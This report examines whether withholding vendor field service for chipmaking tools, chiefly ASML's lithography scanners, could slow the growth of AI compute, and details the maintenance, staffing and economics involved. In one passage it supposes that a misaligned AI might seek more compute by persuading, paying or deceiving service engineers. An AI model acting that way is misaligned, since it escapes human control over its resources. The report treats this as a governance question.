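# Vendor Field Service in Chip Manufacturing as a Brake on AI Compute

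## Chipmaking tools and the people who keep them running

Computer chips are made in fabs, factories that build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The machines in a fab are known as tools, and chipmakers buy them from a small group of vendors, chiefly ASML in the Netherlands; Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States; and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Field service engineers employed by the vendors install the tools in the customer's fab, then maintain and repair them there. The world's supply of compute, the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), therefore depends in part on people who work for neither the chipmaker nor the AI company. Governments already use this dependence against China's chip industry, and some writers on AI risk treat it as a limit on how fast an AI system could expand its own hardware.

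### From wafer to AI chip

ASML's *How microchips are made* explains that firms such as Nvidia design chips but own no fabs, while foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan make chips for other companies under contract. The foundry starts with a polished wafer and adds circuits one layer at a time. *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) and ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describe much the same cycle for each layer. First, a deposition tool lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer. A coater spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film. The lithography tool, or scanner, then shines light through or off a mask that carries the circuit pattern, and its optics shrink the image onto the resist. The most common kind of resist becomes soluble where the light hits it, so developing washes those areas away and leaves a stencil.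 Etching tools use reactive gases or chemical baths to cut into the film through the gaps. The fab also bombards some layers with ions to adjust how well parts of the silicon conduct. It then strips off the remaining resist and begins the next layer. Along the way, metrology and inspection tools check that the lines are the right width, that each layer lines up with the one below, and that the wafer is uncontaminated.

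Making a chip takes dozens of layers, thousands of steps and more than three months, according to Li; ASML gives hundreds of steps and up to six months. MKS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a guide from a company that supplies parts to toolmakers, gives more than 1,000 steps for chips of the 7-nanometre generation. The totals depend on the chip and on what counts as a step. The repetition matters more here than the total, because a wafer returns to the same few classes of machine many times and cannot skip any of them. A shortage of working tools in one class therefore caps the output of the whole line.

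Finally, a diamond saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, or dies, and a packaging plant mounts each die on a substrate that connects it to the rest of the computer. AI chipmakers also place the processor die close to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Processors and memory usually come from separate fabs, so a country that wants to make its own AI chips must keep both kinds of fab running.

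### The vendors

Fabs and packaging plants spent $136.2 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML received $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* lists the same five leaders and reports that their service revenue is growing along with the installed base, the tools already in fabs.

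Supplier concentration varies considerably between chipmaking steps. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, describes deposition as the largest and most diversified segment, process control (measurement and inspection) as dominated by KLA, and lithography as an ASML monopoly. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron all compete in deposition and etching. Tokyo Electron held 91 percent of the 2025 market for machines that coat and develop photoresist, according to Envalith, a third-party summary of the company's results. Its share is essentially 100 percent for the coaters and developers that work with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, according to Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. Lasertec, a Japanese firm, has a near-monopoly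 on tools that inspect EUV masks at the wavelength the scanner uses, according to the same paper.

These shares cover sales of new tools, so they probably understate how much a fab depends on the vendors of tools it already owns. Three companies may compete to sell a fab an etcher, but once it buys one from Lam Research, the machine uses Lam's parts and software. Tokyo Electron can offer to replace that etcher but would struggle to repair it.

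### Why EUV has one supplier

An EUV scanner makes its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, roughly 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors. The German firms Trumpf and Zeiss supply the lasers and mirrors, respectively. A standard machine costs about $180 million and the newest type about $380 million.

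Gilli and colleagues argue that ASML's monopoly rests mainly on the difficulty of getting a machine's subsystems to work together, rather than on any single component, though they grant that the laser or the mirrors would each be a major industrial project. The laser gives off heat and the mask stage shakes as it accelerates, but the mirrors tolerate almost no disturbance from either, and the machine has to run for months of continuous production. ASML's engineers and suppliers learned to manage these interactions over decades of testing and failure, and much of what they know is not written down. On this view, a rival who obtained the blueprints, or even a whole machine, would still lack most of what it needs to build a working copy.

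They count more than 100,000 components (about 700,000 including the parts inside subsystems) from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML reports 5,100 suppliers, but only around 900 of them provide parts and modules for its products. The supply chain that a competitor would have to copy is therefore large, but smaller than the 5,000 figure suggests.

The best evidence for Gilli and colleagues' argument is that China has yet to match even the generation of scanners before EUV, which dates from the late 2000s. That evidence may be weakening. Chinese firms plan to build five of these older scanners in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to figures from The Information cited in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем. Отказ повлечет суровые последствия* (2026). Gilli and colleagues take the first five as a sign that the machines are still in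 development, but that reading will need revision if the 20 arrive on schedule and run at production speed. Western media also reported in December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build an EUV prototype, though a prototype is still far from a machine that a fab can run day and night.

### EUV, immersion DUV and multi-patterning

The older type is the immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanner, which ASML and, on a smaller scale, Nikon of Japan sell. It uses laser light at 193 nanometres and keeps a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer. The gap between the two generations follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print, its critical dimension (CD):

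$$CD = k_1 \cdot \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather, and k₁ is a factor that engineers can lower by tuning the process. The water film raises NA to about 1.35 in current immersion machines, while EUV mirrors have an NA of only 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest model. λ/NA is therefore 143 nanometres for immersion DUV and 41 for standard EUV. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its lower NA limits the gain in resolution to about 3.5 times. In theory k₁ cannot fall below 0.25 for a single exposure, so the finest lines are about 36 nanometres for immersion DUV and 10 for standard EUV.

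Names such as "7-nanometre" label a generation of chips, not the size of any part. The densest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip has lines roughly 20 nanometres wide. EUV, unlike immersion DUV, can print them in one exposure.

Multi-patterning overcomes this limit by combining coarse patterns into a finer one. In its simplest form, called litho-etch-litho-etch, the fab prints every second line of the pattern, etches those lines into the film, coats the wafer with fresh resist, shifts the pattern by half a spacing and prints the lines in between. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips this way on DUV machines, and that the method lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI chips.

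Multi-patterning adds work at every layer that needs it. Each extra exposure requires its own mask, coating, developing and etching. The second pattern must also land exactly between the lines of the first, and each pass is another chance to spoil the chip. Small losses compound, so if 30 additional passes each ruined one chip in a hundred, about a quarter of the output would be lost (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). Gilli and colleagues write that no alternative to EUV exists at 5 nanometres and below, but they also describe multi-patterning there as "progressively less competitive", a weaker claim that is probably more accurate. Cost and yield are what limit DUV, so a state that cares more about having AI chips than about their price can push it further than a commercial foundry would.

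A fab that relies on multi-patterning also needs more scanner hours for every chip, so it loses more of its output for each hour a scanner is idle. DUV service matters outside China too. According to ASML, DUV machines print most of the layers in chips, and fabs with EUV scanners use both types.

### Who works on a tool

A fab's own technicians run the scanners on its production line, watch their output and do some of the routine upkeep. How much they do depends on the tool, the contract and what the vendor has taught them. According to ASML's *Technical Support Engineer* advertisement, the company's customer-support organisation handles installation, qualification (proving that the tool meets its specification), repair and maintenance, as well as "the necessary transfer of know-how to the customer". Customers can therefore take over some of the vendor's work, and a customer who expects to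 lose the vendor has a strong reason to do so.

Vendors divide field service into levels. The first-line engineer in ASML's *Field Service Engineer* advertisement works at the customer's site and deals with the customer every day. Specialists handle faults that the field team cannot fix. According to ASML's *Senior Technical Support Engineer* advertisement, the specialists for DUV machines in North America are based at a support centre in Arizona and work with colleagues in Taiwan and the Netherlands. ASML employs around 10,000 customer-support staff in total.

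The engineers depend on parts makers. Outside suppliers provide about 80 percent of ASML's bill of materials, so ASML could not keep its machines running for long without them. A fab that lost ASML's help would have to get parts directly from several hundred specialist firms, many of them in countries that might enforce the same ban.

With this support, about 95 percent of the systems that ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. To keep a scanner line from the early 1990s running until at least 2035, ASML has had to redesign obsolete electronics, recover lost documentation and reverse-engineer its own product as the engineers who knew it retired.

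### Tools, installation and service as separate levers

An export control forbids companies to send listed goods, software, technology or assistance to certain countries or customers without a government licence. ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV scanner to China (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*), and it needs a Dutch licence to export its immersion DUV machines.

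A vendor can refuse to sell a tool, decline to install one that the customer has already bought, or end service on tools that have run for years, and a government can force it to do any of these. Ending service means withdrawing the vendor's engineers, spare parts, software updates and remote help. Governments have already treated these steps differently. In April 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that the company could still install what it had sold in China but could not use American content to service a limited number of advanced systems there (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*). The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress since April 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop both sales and servicing of key tools in China.

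A rough formula shows how the measures differ. Where scanners are the bottleneck,

$$\text{good chips per hour} \approx \frac{N \cdot A \cdot W \cdot g}{e}$$

with N the number of installed scanners, A their availability (the share of time in which they are fit to work), W the exposures each completes per hour when running, counted in whole wafers, e the exposures each wafer needs, and g the good chips on a finished wafer. A ban on new tools stops N from growing. A refusal to install keeps delivered machines from adding to N. A service cut-off lowers A, and as the machines drift out of tolerance it lowers g as well. If availability fell from 90 to 45 percent, the fab would lose as much output as if half its scanners had vanished. None of these measures touches the AI chips already at work in data centres. They slow the growth of compute and leave the existing stock alone.

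Stockpiling makes servicing more important. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and a ban on new sales would not affect those machines. Smuggling has a similar effect. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected an EUV scanner had reached China; ASML denied it, and nobody has published evidence. A smuggled scanner would arrive without the people who install it and keep it in tolerance.

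### A brake on compute, and against whom

This report examines whether cutting off service, alone or together with a refusal to sell and install tools, could deliberately slow the growth of compute. The idea is part of a wider argument about governing AI through its hardware. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical, measurable and made by a highly concentrated supply chain, and because a seller can deny it to a particular buyer. They list changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of this control, though they disagree about which uses are desirable. Their case concerns access to chips. Withholding service would extend the same power to deny access to chipmaking machines that a buyer already owns.

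How well this brake works depends on the target. The method is partly in use against rival states, which can respond by training their own engineers, making their own parts and retaliating. It looks poorly targeted against a single AI company, since the company probably owns no fab and the foundry that makes its chips also serves its competitors and much of the electronics industry. The hardest target to reason about is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. If such a system tried to get more compute than humans would give it, it would need working fabs, which for now need field service engineers. The brake would work only as long as the AI could not persuade, pay or deceive those engineers, or build machines to replace them.

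## What vendor engineers do: technical descriptions

A service cut-off hurts a fab only to the extent that the fab cannot do the vendor's work itself. Much of that work is laborious but routine, such as bolting modules together or following a written procedure to replace a worn part. Diagnosis is harder for the fab to take over, and an EUV scanner needs both kinds of work from the day it arrives.

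### Delivery and assembly

ASML normally assembles and tests a scanner in its own factory, then takes it apart and ships it in modules. The EUV machine at Micron's research fab in Boise, Idaho, came from the Netherlands on three Boeing 747 freighters, according to *It's the most indispensable machine in the world*, To Vima's newspaper profile of Brienna Hall, the ASML engineer who maintains it. The newest type, High-NA EUV, is bulkier. ASML began shipping the first one to Intel in December 2023, as Middleton (2024) reports in *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*. The whole machine filled more than 250 crates in 43 freight containers, according to Converge Digest.

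Field engineers unload a machine's components at the fab, inspect them for damage, and then assemble, align and test the machine, according to ASML's *CS - EUV F18B Field Service Engineer* advertisement. Techzine's *Intel and ASML install first EUV lithography system in Europe* reports that a hundred ASML specialists supervised the installation of the scanner at Intel's fab in Ireland. The scanner has 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts, more than a kilometre of tubing and 700 connections for electricity, gases and chemicals, and occupies four levels of the building.

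Intel's first High-NA machine, in Oregon, needed more people. Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* expected 250 engineers from ASML and Intel to take about six months. They finished assembly in just under five, according to Braun's *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*. Intel then started calibration, which Guru3D's *Intel shares unboxing video* expected to take several more weeks or months. This was the first High-NA scanner any customer had installed, so familiar models presumably go in faster. ASML can now also save time by assembling the machine for the first time in the customer's fab, which avoids taking it apart and rebuilding it, as AleksandarK reports in *Intel Completes Second ASML High-NA EUV Machine Installation*, citing a Taiwanese news site.

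None of these figures shows how much of the work the chipmaker's own people did. The 250 in Oregon include both companies' engineers, and the 100 in Ireland don't include the people they supervised. A large chipmaker could probably supply most of the labour for lifting, cabling and plumbing, but not for aligning the machine.

### Qualification

Before a scanner is used in production, ASML tests it against numerical limits in its own factory and again at the customer's site. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) gives the limits for the NXE:3800E, a recent standard EUV scanner. The width of printed lines may vary by at most 0.7 nanometres across a wafer. Overlay, the error in placing one layer on top of another, may be at most 0.9 nanometres, about the width of four silicon atoms, when two different machines print the layers. The machine must also expose at least 220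 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, where dose is the light energy that reaches each patch of resist.

Even a correctly assembled machine can remain below its full specification long after delivery. In the first half of 2025, ASML was still upgrading NXE:3800E scanners already in customers' fabs "to bring them to full specification", according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). A fab that lost ASML's help soon after delivery might have a working scanner that never reached its rated speed.

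### The parts that wear out

Much of the wear in an EUV scanner happens in its light source. Fomenkov (2019), in *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM*, explains how the source works. The droplet generator melts tin in a heated vessel, and gas pressure pushes the liquid through a filter and a fine nozzle. Vibrations break the jet into small droplets, which merge into larger, evenly spaced ones about 27 micrometres across. One laser pulse flattens each droplet and a second turns it into plasma. A curved mirror called the collector gathers the light and sends it into the scanner. The power that reaches the scanner depends on all of these parts:

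$$P_{EUV} \propto P_{laser} \cdot CE \cdot R \cdot (1 - m)$$

P_laser is the power of the drive laser, CE is the share of that power the plasma converts into EUV light, R is the reflectivity of the collector, and m is the share of power held in reserve to correct uneven pulses. In 2019 sources, CE was about 6 percent, R was 41 percent and m was 10 percent. Because the terms multiply, a 10 percent fall in any of the first three reduces the light by 10 percent.

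The collector, a mirror 650 millimetres wide, sits close to the plasma, which sprays it with tin. ASML fills the vessel with low-pressure hydrogen to slow the tin down. Hydrogen atoms also react with tin on the mirror to form SnH₄, a gas that pumps remove. This cleaning is incomplete, so the mirror slowly becomes less reflective. In the NXE:3400B, the main production model of 2019, the collector lost about 0.15 percent of its reflectivity for every billion pulses, or every 5.6 hours of firing at 50,000 pulses a second. Fomenkov gives a collector life of more than 100 billion pulses. At that rate, 100 billion pulses take 23 days of continuous firing and reduce reflectivity by about 15 percent. Collectors last more calendar days than that because the source pauses between exposures.

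When a scanner's collector dims, the scanner exposes each part of the wafer for longer, because the resist needs a fixed dose of light. This avoids spoiling chips but lowers throughput, which is why ASML specifies the speed of the NXE:3800E with a clean collector. A service cut-off would therefore reduce exposures per hour before it reduced availability, and a fab could record a scanner as fully available while its output shrank.

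Trouble in the droplet generator is more likely to affect the dose. If droplets drift out of the laser's focus, some pulses are weak. The source then has to hold more power in reserve, or parts of the wafer get the wrong exposure. Overlay depends mostly on other parts. To improve overlay in recent models, ASML has made the wafer clamps flatter, cooled the mask stage better and corrected for heating in the mirrors. If these parts drift, the scanner may keep its speed while more of its chips fail.

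Droplet generators lasted about 100 hours in 2014 and more than 1,000 in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019). Later that year Fomenkov reported an average of more than 700 hours, or about a month, in customers' fabs, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Older light sources also had to shut down whenever they ran out of tin, but those in the NXE:3400C and later machines can be refilled while running.

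To replace one of these parts, engineers diagnose the fault, open the machine, change the part and bring the light back within specification. ASML counts all four steps in the repair time, which it calls "green to green". By that measure, a collector swap took 120 hours on the NXE:3300B, 50 on the NXE:3350B and 28 on the NXE:3400B. For the NXE:3400C, ASML aimed for less than eight hours. It added separate doors for reaching the collector and the inside of the vessel, mounted sensors directly on the vessel so that the light would recover faster, and eliminated manual adjustment of the laser beam.

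The amount of skilled labour a scanner needs therefore depends partly on its design, and ASML has reduced it sharply. But the fab still has to obtain the replacement collector, however easy it is to fit. With newer designs, a fab facing a cut-off may be limited by a shortage of parts rather than of engineers.

The drive laser wears less visibly, but its upkeep includes replacing pumps and cleaning the cooling-water circuits. It is a carbon dioxide laser with four amplifiers in a row, and it stands on the floor beneath the scanner. A DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, in which electric discharges excite a gas, and has no tin or collector. The discharges erode the electrodes and the gas degrades, so engineers have to refresh the gas and eventually replace the laser chamber.

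### Scheduled maintenance and repair

ASML's *CS - EUV Associate Engineer* advertisement, for a junior post in Tainan, Taiwan, describes the maintenance routine. Every day or shift, technicians review alarms and trends in key readings, look for leaks, listen for odd noises, and check vibration and temperature. Each week they clean the area and inspect the cooling, gas and vacuum systems. Monthly and quarterly work includes changing filters, checking seals and lubrication, and recalibrating the machine against its reference values. After any job, they test for leaks and confirm that the machine works properly. They work in pairs, and a second person checks each critical step.

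The same advertisement lists replacing the droplet generator as a basic task and replacing the collector as an advanced one. ASML requires at most three years' experience and accepts some applicants with less than one. So even the collector replacement seems to follow a procedure that a junior technician can learn, with a more senior engineer at hand. This is evidence that some of the work doesn't need rare expertise.

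For planned work, known as a scheduled down, ASML's engineers agree on a time slot with the customer and gather the parts, tools and instructions beforehand. They cannot prepare this way for an unscheduled down, which can cost the customer thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*. ASML keeps spare parts near its customers and says it meets more than 99 percent of parts requests within 24 hours. Repairs would take much longer at a fab cut off from that stock, even if the fab had hired all of ASML's local engineers.

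### Upgrades and relocation

Upgrades swap hardware or software to make an installed scanner faster or more precise. ASML says the NXE:3800E now reaches 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. Much of the gain came from a stronger light source, which *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes to changes to the droplet generator, laser, collector and plasma controls. A fab that loses upgrades keeps its current output but misses later improvements, so withdrawing them is a weak way to stop production and a somewhat better way to slow its growth.

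Relocating a scanner repeats most of the installation. Intel's Irish scanner came from Oregon on four 747s, and ASML's specialists then had to oversee its assembly. ASML sells relocation as a service that includes planning, engineers and the rental of special tooling. Anyone who moved a scanner without ASML would need substitutes for that tooling and would have to realign and requalify the machine.

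### From trainee to factory expert

ASML divides field service work by experience, according to its job advertisements. Its most junior field engineers in Wuxi, China, carry out predefined maintenance and diagnosis under supervision, while senior engineers decide how to approach each problem. Engineers at the next grade, in Dalian, make standard repairs on their own, coach juniors, train customers in routine maintenance, and pass problems they cannot solve to second-line support. Both posts presumably involve DUV machines, given the ban on EUV exports to China.

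The EUV posts in Taiwan follow the same pattern. In its *CS - EUV Technical Support Engineer (Source)* advertisement, ASML seeks specialists who trace recurring faults to their causes using system logs, sensor data and trends. They help on site and remotely and contribute to field teams' troubleshooting procedures. Above them are experts such as Teun Dingemans, a physicist who designs diagnostic methods and had worked at ASML for 18 years when the company profiled him.

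Local teams resolve about 95 percent of issues themselves, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. For the rest, they turn to ASML's regional support network. A ban on remote support alone would therefore probably leave most repairs unaffected, as long as the local engineers stayed. But the figure counts all issues equally, and the 5 percent that local teams can't resolve probably include a disproportionate share of the faults that keep a scanner down for days.

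Hall trained for nearly a year before ASML cleared her to work on an EUV machine alone. She began with a month of classes in Taiwan on the machine's parts, followed by on-the-job training in Boise and months of further courses in Taiwan, San Diego and Germany. Gilli and colleagues also say training takes close to a year, though they seem to rely on the same profile. ASML's *EUV Field Service Engineer (F25)* advertisement is better corroboration, since it requires new engineers in Taichung to spend their first year training on the job in Kaohsiung.

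A year of training is short compared with the time it takes to build a fab, so the need for training alone would not protect ASML's position for long. But engineers who train in a year have working machines, experienced colleagues and ASML's courses. Someone teaching themselves on a scanner that their employer cannot risk breaking would take longer, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much longer.

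### Diagnosis and unwritten knowledge

During the visit that To Vima describes, Hall had two hours to work on the scanner. She climbed into a cabinet and found a water hose that was not cooling properly because of a blockage in the line. When she touched the hose, she felt a slight distortion. If it had burst, a leak sensor would have stopped the whole machine. The next scheduled downtime was three weeks away, so she explained the risk to a Micron official, who authorised her to repair it at once. She drained the line into two hardware-store buckets, fitted a new hose and attached temperature sensors.

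This episode only partly supports the claim by Gilli and colleagues, who cite it as evidence that diagnosis is often intuitive and uncodified. ASML's engineers already knew that the circuit was under strain and had planned to deal with it, so Hall mainly learned by touch how urgent the problem had become. The sensors she attached would let a colleague monitor the line's temperature without touching it. Once someone has found the fault, engineers can write this kind of knowledge into a procedure. The episode is also a single incident, witnessed by a journalist whom ASML and Micron had let into the fab, so it cannot show how often repairs depend on an engineer's feel for the machine.

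Rare faults are probably a better argument for the vendor's advantage. A fab that sees a particular failure once in five years has little chance to become good at fixing it, however skilled its staff. ASML's engineers learn from scanners in every customer's fab, while a chipmaker learns mainly from its own. ASML keeps a database of best practices and performance benchmarks and is now applying maintenance experience from standard EUV machines to High-NA ones, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML expects High-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*.

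### What a chipmaker could do itself

Chipmakers already do more of the upkeep on simpler tools. An etching tool is essentially a group of vacuum chambers in which plasma eats into the wafer and, more slowly, into the chamber's lining. Technicians periodically open a chamber, replace the worn rings and liners, clean it, pump the air out again and run test wafers. The fab's staff often do this and call the vendor for harder faults, though this varies by fab and contract. A large fab has many similar chambers, so its technicians get constant practice, and one idle chamber reduces output only slightly.

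EUV scanners are far fewer, each idle hour costs more, and a clumsy repair can damage a mirror that only Zeiss makes. These are good reasons to leave the work to ASML while it is available, but they do not prove that the fab's staff could never learn it. ASML's training centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan already teach customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines. Chipmakers also do some diagnosis themselves. According to a book by the Dutch journalist Marc Hijink, which To Vima cites, Intel once traced a lithography problem to a change in the wind, which was carrying methane from nearby dairy farms into its fab.

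Job advertisements and company profiles cannot establish how much of the servicing a chipmaker could do itself if forced to. They describe how ASML divides the work under normal conditions, when the customer can call for help, and ASML has a commercial interest in presenting its service as indispensable. A fab with no alternative would accept slower repairs, more broken parts and lower yields than any paying customer tolerates today. Only evidence from fabs that have lost vendor service can show how well such a fab could keep running.

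### Availability and lost output

Published availability figures for EUV are incomplete, and those for standard scanners are mostly historical. Farrar reported availability of up to 70 percent for EUV light sources when chipmakers had only five in their fabs. According to WikiChip Fuse, by July 2019 availability was about 70 percent for the worst fifth of EUV systems and approaching 85 percent for the best fifth, compared with about 95 percent for DUV machines. In November 2019 Fomenkov reported more than 85 percent over 13 weeks, but this figure is not directly comparable because it covers only the light source and excludes time spent on upgrades. ASML expected the NXE:3400C to exceed 90 percent.

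The newest figures are for High-NA machines, which reached 80 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *阿斯麥2026Q1業績直播* (業績會第一現場, 2026). This is a weak source because it is an AI-generated summary of ASML's results call. Bits&Chips reports a target of 90 percent for the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term. New EUV models thus start out less reliable than mature ones even with full vendor support, which suggests that a fab that had to learn alone could fare worse.

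The difference between 90 and 80 percent is larger than it may look. A year has 8,760 hours, so a scanner is down for 876 hours at 90 percent availability and for 1,752 at 80 percent. At 230 wafers an hour, the extra 876 hours cost

$$876 \times 230 \approx 201{,}000 \text{ wafer exposures a year.}$$

If each finished wafer needed 20 EUV exposures, that would be about 10,000 finished wafers from a single machine.

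Real losses would be smaller, because scanners rarely run at their rated speed around the clock. Maas and colleagues report that the most any single machine had averaged over a week by early 2023 was just over 2,900 wafers a day. That model was rated at 160 an hour, or 3,840 a day, so the record was about three-quarters of the theoretical maximum. Scaling the example down by the same proportion gives a loss of about 150,000 exposures, or 7,600 finished wafers. Most machines did much less. Of the 181 that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022, only 51 exposed more than half a million wafers that year, though some of the others had only just arrived. A fab whose scanners have spare hours can make up for some downtime, so the same fall in availability would reduce output most where demand for chips already keeps every scanner busy.

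## How large the dependence is: company records

Chipmakers paid ASML €8.2 billion in 2025 to service and upgrade machines they already owned, up from €6.5 billion in 2024. That was 25.1 percent of the company's €32.7 billion in sales, compared with 23.0 percent the year before. ASML attributes the increase to a larger installed base, heavier machine use by some customers, and more upgrades to EUV scanners.

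These sums overstate what chipmakers spend on keeping their machines running, because ASML reports service and upgrades as a single line. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, writes that upgrades to NXE:3800E scanners already in customers' fabs moved "a substantial portion of EUV system revenue" into the service line. Part of the rise in service's share therefore reflects when customers paid for their EUV machines, not a greater need for upkeep. ASML also doesn't seem to expect service to grow faster than machine sales. In 2024 it forecast that service and upgrades would bring in €11–13 billion of its €44–60 billion in revenue in 2030, or 22 to 25 percent.

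Revenue is also a poor guide to what replacing ASML's service and upgrades would cost. ASML spent €4.0 billion providing them in 2025 and earned a gross margin of 51 percent, close to the 53 percent it earned on new machines. A fab that did the same work as efficiently would spend only about half of what it now pays ASML. In practice, the fab would be much less efficient, at least for the first few years, and would have to pay for its own mistakes.

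ASML has about 10,000 customer-support employees, so the €4.0 billion cost comes to roughly €400,000 for each of them. An engineer probably costs much less than that, so most of the money probably pays for parts and upgrade hardware. Labour's share may be smaller still, because some of these employees install new machines and ASML may book their pay as a cost of selling those machines. On this evidence, a ban that withdrew the engineers but let parts through would leave most of the service, measured by cost, in place.

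Many of those parts are reused. ASML reuses 90 percent of the parts returned from customers' fabs and its own factories. A fab that had stockpiled spares before a cut-off could install each one once, but before using it again would have to learn to refurbish it or find someone who could. A large stockpile would therefore run down faster than the same number of parts held by ASML.

### Engineers per tool

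ASML's 10,000 customer-support employees make up a little under a quarter of its workforce. That figure includes applications specialists, who help customers tune their processes, although Gilli and colleagues describe all 10,000 as engineers working inside customers' fabs. The number who can repair a scanner is therefore lower, but ASML doesn't report it.

The number of machines is even less certain. ASML reports "thousands" of systems in fabs around the world without giving a total. It has been more exact about EUV. In a document that it circulated in Washington in 2026, it counted 314 EUV scanners in operation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The number of support staff per tool depends almost entirely on which machines one counts:

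| Machines counted | Number | Support staff per machine |
|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners in operation | 314 | 32 |
| All scanners sold in 2023–2025 | 1,194 | 8 |
| An assumed fleet of 5,000 | 5,000 | 2 |

The first ratio is far too high because the same organisation also supports DUV scanners, which are much more numerous. The second is too high because most scanners ASML sold before 2023 are still in use. Two per machine is probably closest, but it relies on a guess about fleet size. It also leaves out ASML's measurement and inspection tools, of which the company sold 208 in 2025 alone.

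Even an accurate average of two people per machine would not show how much more labour an EUV scanner needs than a DUV one. If each of the 314 EUV scanners needed 10 people, they would take 3,140 of the 10,000 and leave about 1.5 for each other machine in a fleet of 5,000. If each needed 20, about 0.8 would be left for each other machine. Both splits are believable, and both give the same average.

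Shift work further reduces the number of staff available at once. According to Gilli and colleagues, the support staff work twelve-hour shifts, day and night. Filling one post around the clock takes four people working 42 hours a week, or about five once holidays, illness and training are included. If all 10,000 worked this way, only 2,000 to 2,500 would be on duty at any moment, about one for every two machines in the assumed fleet. Some of these staff would be installing new scanners.

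So a fab mostly depends on a shared pool of people, not on a crew assigned to each machine. The pool is hard to copy on a small scale. A fab with ten scanners that hired two people for each would have 20 employees, but only four or five on duty at a time to cover the light source, optics, wafer stages and software. ASML can instead send a specialist from another site.

The size of the workforce, however, is not much of an obstacle to a large state, because ten thousand people is a small number for a national training programme. ASML itself has expanded quickly, and 52 percent of its employees have been there for less than five years. It trains its own engineers because, as it warns investors, people with the expertise it needs are scarce and rarely come from other industries.

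A state could also try to hire people who work for ASML. About 4 percent of ASML's employees leave each year. If support staff leave at the same rate, roughly 400 of them leave annually, and a fab that had lost ASML's service would have good reason to make them offers.

### Limits on what engineers know and may work on

ASML tries to limit how much of its knowledge leaves with them. It uses confidentiality agreements with employees, customers and development partners, and security systems meant to detect theft. Even so, it tells investors that it has suffered theft of intellectual property, and that both employees and outsiders have attempted it. In 2018 a US court found that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen ASML's secrets (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

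ASML also needs US licences before foreign nationals can work on some programmes involving controlled American items, and reports that these licences have become harder to get. The requirement keeps some knowledge from people who might take it to China, but it also reduces the number of engineers ASML can assign to the work.

The division of labour probably protects ASML more than either. Gilli and colleagues argue that no single person knows enough to reproduce an EUV machine, because the knowledge is spread across many units of many companies. This is a good argument about building a scanner, but it is weaker when applied to maintenance. A field engineer who can replace a collector mirror and restore the light to specification already has much of the knowledge a cut-off fab would want, even if she doesn't know how to make the mirror.

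### Customers, rivals and other vendors

ASML lists, among the risks to its service revenue, the possibility that customers will do more of the work themselves or hire third parties. This is weak evidence that customers are doing so, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. ASML also does not distinguish between a 30-year-old DUV machine and a new EUV scanner. But the disclosure is evidence against the strongest claims about dependence, that only the vendor can do any of the work.

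Vendors also depend on chipmakers. ASML's largest customer paid it €7.8 billion in 2025, or 23.9 percent of its sales, and its two largest customers together accounted for 38 percent. ASML would therefore be very reluctant to withdraw service from one of them on its own initiative, so cutting off a leading chipmaker would almost certainly require a government order.

A fab that kept ASML's service could still lose service from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA or Tokyo Electron. ASML has about a fifth of the equipment market. If the other vendors employed as many support staff per dollar of equipment sales as ASML does, the industry would have around 50,000 support staff. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Etching and deposition tools are cheaper than scanners, so each billion dollars buys more machines to maintain, but fabs often do more of that maintenance themselves.

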